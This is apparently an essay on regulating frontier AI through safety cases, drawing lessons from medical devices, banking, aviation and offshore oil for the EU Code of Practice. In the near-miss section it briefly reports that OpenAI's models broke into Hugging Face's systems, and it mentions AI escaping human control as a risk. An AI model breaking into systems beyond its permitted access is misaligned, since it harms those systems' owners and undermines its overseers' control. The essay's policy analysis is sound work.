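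This rule is much stricter than the predicate chains that the FDA accepts for medical devices. A developer can't use it for a model that is clearly more capable than the reference model. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, its main use is for smaller models, because a developer that has shown its largest model to be safe has little left to do for the smaller ones released with it. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the full work, whereas a device manufacturer can go on citing a recalled predicate.

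But the code shares two weaknesses with the device law. Models from before July 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, can serve as references without having completed the full assessment, much as devices from before 1976 could serve as predicates. The conditions also don't prevent a model that qualified by comparison from becoming the reference for the next one.

Small differences could therefore add up. Suppose a reference model gets 40 percent on a 200-question test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the developer considers any score below 50 percent acceptable. Each later model scores 2 percentage points higher than the one before, a difference the developer treats as negligible.

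| Model | Score | Gap from the previous model | Gap from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 40% | | |
| First successor | 42% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 44% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 46% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 48% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 50% | 2 points | 10 points |

On a test this short, two equally capable models will often differ by 5 points by chance, so no single step would look suspicious. The 10-point gap between the fifth model and the original is large enough to notice, but by then the safety margin is gone. The code's instruction to allow for measurement error would shorten such a chain but not rule it out. Requiring every comparison to use the original, fully assessed model would stop the chain with little extra work, since the developer would only have to keep that model available and rerun some light tests.

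The comparison also depends on good tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. If two models answer nearly every question correctly, their equal scores are weak evidence that they are equally safe.

Comparison can be a reasonable argument. European railway regulation accepts it as one of three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, and Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar option for AI. Anthropic has gone further by claiming that its assessment of two Claude models also covers future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

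### Models already in use

Grandfathering is a smaller problem for hosted AI than it was for power plants. A coal boiler can run for fifty years, but a company that hosts its own model can change it or switch it off in a day. Under the EU code, developers should restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are no longer acceptable. New models also replace old ones quickly, so a rule that covered only new models would probably apply to most AI use within a year or two.

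Customers can still make withdrawal difficult. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but complaints led it to restore the model for paying users within days. A hospital or bank that had built software around a particular model would have better reasons to object.

A developer cannot recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download. The code's security duties end when a developer publishes a model's weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than a model anyone can download. This second exemption is sensible, because thieves gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free. But a single release can then lower the security requirement for every weaker model without any change to the code's text. The rule's protective effect would drift, and tightening the rule later could not undo that. A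 developer that plans to release weights should therefore need a stronger safety case than one that can still switch its model off.

### Checking the developer's own evidence

The German banks' estimates were too low where a low figure saved them capital. AI developers have a similar incentive, because a model that stays below a danger threshold needs fewer safeguards. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions. In November, METR found that Anthropic's next report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

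These reviews don't show that Anthropic was biased, and outsiders' predictions had been further off. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more in late September.

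Bank regulators had the advantage of eventually seeing which borrowers defaulted. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare to provide a comparable record, but a safety case contains many smaller claims that a reviewer can check. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a developer claims a success rate for a technique that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and can compare it with the actual rate after release. If the claimed rate is 99.9 percent, a sample of 10,000 harmful requests should produce about 10 failures, and 40 failures would show that the claim was wrong. A popular chatbot could supply such a sample quickly, whereas confirming a very low default rate could take a bank supervisor 20 years.

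The EU code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. A regulator could record these forecasts and see which companies are regularly too optimistic. This would cost almost nothing, but it would work only if the regulator could see the original forecasts and independent measurements of the later models.

### How fast the models change

The chairs of the EU code recommended updating it regularly, "such as every 2 years", which would be quick for most of the regulators in the historical cases. The table shows how much AI has changed over such periods, using METR's estimates of the longest programming tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. The newsletter Understanding AI collected the figures.

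| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

If regulators had written a rule when o1 came out and planned to review it every two years, the first review would be due this month. At least four notable models have appeared since o1, including the last three in the table and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Version numbers are partly marketing, but the task length grew 18-fold in the first 14 months. If OSHA had started a safety standard when GPT-4 came out and taken its average of seven years and nine months, the standard would be ready in December 2030.

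The pace of AI progress has probably increased. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, a regulator would need a review about every 13 months to see no more change than it once saw in two years. When METR includes other companies' models, the estimate falls to 1.4, which implies a review every 17 months. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

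The fast pace of AI development also helps regulators. In older industries, they often had to impose new requirements on equipment that had been running for decades, but an AI developer applies for something new every few months. Regulators can ask for better evidence with each application without reopening an old approval, and they can also ask for it in the code's six-monthly reports on the most capable models. The standard by which the AI Office judges those reports changes more slowly. The chairs suggested that the office issue guidance between reviews and, in rare cases, emergency updates that take effect immediately.

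### Accidents and near misses

Waiting for an incident shock is a worse strategy for AI than it was for oil platforms. Most of the disasters that led to stricter rules were terrible but limited. After Piper Alpha, Britain could hold an inquiry and rewrite its offshore rules. A model that helped someone start a pandemic, or that escaped human control, might do so much damage that stricter rules afterwards would hardly make up for it.

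Smaller accidents may come first, but nobody can count on many. In a hypothetical example, if each serious AI accident has a one in five chance of being catastrophic, the chance of three lesser ones coming first is 0.8³, or 51 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is one in two, that falls to 12.5 percent. More capable models can do more damage, so the chance that an accident is catastrophic probably rises over time.

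Near misses can provide some of the lessons of accidents if people hear about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system, run by NASA, through which crews from any airline could report such events.

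AI has the beginnings of something similar. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, METR independently investigated the models' behavior. Under the EU code, a near miss involving one company's model can require other companies with similar models to reassess their own. But the code's reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, apply only to serious incidents, so competitors may never find out about near misses. A confidential reporting system run by a body that can't punish anyone would be cheap, and aviation's has lasted fifty years. But there are so few AI companies that readers could easily guess which one had reported an event.

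Near misses also put less pressure on governments than deaths do. Even a fatal accident may not lead regulators to do enough. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash followed less than five months later.

### Positions on starting with immature safety cases

Buhl and colleagues want developers to practise making safety cases now, but think nobody should deploy a sufficiently advanced system until its developer can make an adequate case for it. The history supports their idea of letting reviewers advise first and decide later. A company that has received only advice has no approval to defend, so it has less invested in the first version. But reviewers may never move from advising to deciding, and the advisory stage could become permanent, as the FDA's device comparisons did.

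Feakins and colleagues also want safety cases, but of a different kind. They point out that supporters justify the method by its record in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. If AI developers leave out what those industries do, such as managing hazards from the first design decisions to decommissioning, that record no longer supports the method. An early law could make this worse by training developers and reviewers to expect only test results at release. The European diesel test is a good precedent for this worry, because the limits tightened for years while the test stayed inadequate.

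A safety case written late can also give false confidence. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found in 2009 that the people who produced it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Buhl and colleagues cite this review in arguing that safety cases need capable reviewers, and suggest that an outside group could also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

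People who want strict rules first can cite British offshore platforms, where the regulator had the power to refuse safety cases from the beginning. They can also argue that there is no time to tighten rules gradually. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and he lists stopping the labs as an available option. But strict bills have so far failed or lost their strictest parts, as in California and New York.

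Whether to accept a weak rule or hold out for a strict one depends mostly on how much the weak rule reduces the chance of getting the strict one. Suppose a strict rule is worth 100 and a weak one 20, and holding out gives a 30 percent chance of the strict rule and otherwise nothing. Holding out is then worth 30. If the weak rule has a chance q of later being tightened into the strict one, accepting it is worth 20 + 80q, ignoring the delay. Accepting is better if q is above 12.5 percent, so the weak rule could more than halve the chance of a strict one and still be the better choice. If the weak rule were worth only 5, q would have to be above about 26 percent. It therefore matters a lot to campaigners how much good the weak rule does by itself.

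Others would not require safety cases yet. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. A company that has to argue that its system is safe will naturally look for supporting evidence. David Sacks prefers product liability. Fear of lawsuits probably helped popcorn workers, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

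### Remedies and what they would cost

Legislators could write a safety-case requirement so that its first version is harder to entrench. Expiry dates have the best historical support, since they would have ended the coal exemption without a dispute over what counts as a major modification. Buhl and colleagues mention that a safety case might be valid for two years, but one year seems more sensible at the present pace of AI development.

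The main expense of yearly expiry would be staff. The chairs of the EU code expected it to cover 5 to 15 developers. Suppose each developer releases four major models a year, and reviewing one risk takes four person-months, as the outside review of DeepMind's case did. The code requires every developer to assess four risks: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Reviewing all four for every new model would take 27 to 80 full-time staff. Renewing every approval after a year would double that, unless developers had retired the older models by then. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A government could therefore afford yearly expiry, but only if reviewers with the right skills will work for it.

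An expiry date is most useful if the developer then has to make its case again from the beginning. The French reactor reviews, which put a similar burden on the operator, led to expensive improvements. The EU code asks developers to list the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A law could go further and automatically suspend an approval when one of those conditions occurs. Developers would pay for the repeated work, and customers would be less certain which models they could keep using. Developers would also have a reason to describe the conditions vaguely, so the regulator would need the power to reject a list.

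A minimum standard that rises with the evidence would protect against reviewers getting used to weak cases. For example, if outside testers showed that a standard test had missed a dangerous ability, a better test could become compulsory for all developers after six months unless the regulator published a reason to keep the old one. The code already requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, a standard that in theory rises without any revision. Under American water law, the EPA also had to require the best available technology, but it had to turn this into numerical limits for each industry and then left most of them unchanged. An automatic rule avoids that problem but will lead to some mistakes, because a new test may be worse than it looks and developers will have paid to adopt it. Feakins and colleagues would probably object if the list of compulsory tests grew so long that developers stopped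 thinking about anything else.

Regulators could also publish their reasons for accepting each case, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. The limit on fine particles got stricter partly because outsiders could compare the EPA's decisions with its scientists' advice. Some details would have to stay secret because they could help attackers or competitors. METR handled this by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which Anthropic had redacted. Preparing a public version would slow each decision, perhaps by weeks.

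Another problem with publishing reasons is that the next developer can quote them. A law could forbid developers from citing an earlier acceptance as precedent, while still letting them reuse the underlying test results. This would remove the feature of the 510(k) pathway that did most to keep its baseline low. At least in the United States, the ban would have to be in the statute, because courts expect an agency that changes its policy to give good reasons, and more detailed ones if companies have relied on the old policy. The ban would also make decisions less predictable. Two developers with nearly identical models might get different answers, and smaller companies would find it harder to know what evidence to prepare. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its current expectations every year, with a warning that next year's may be higher.
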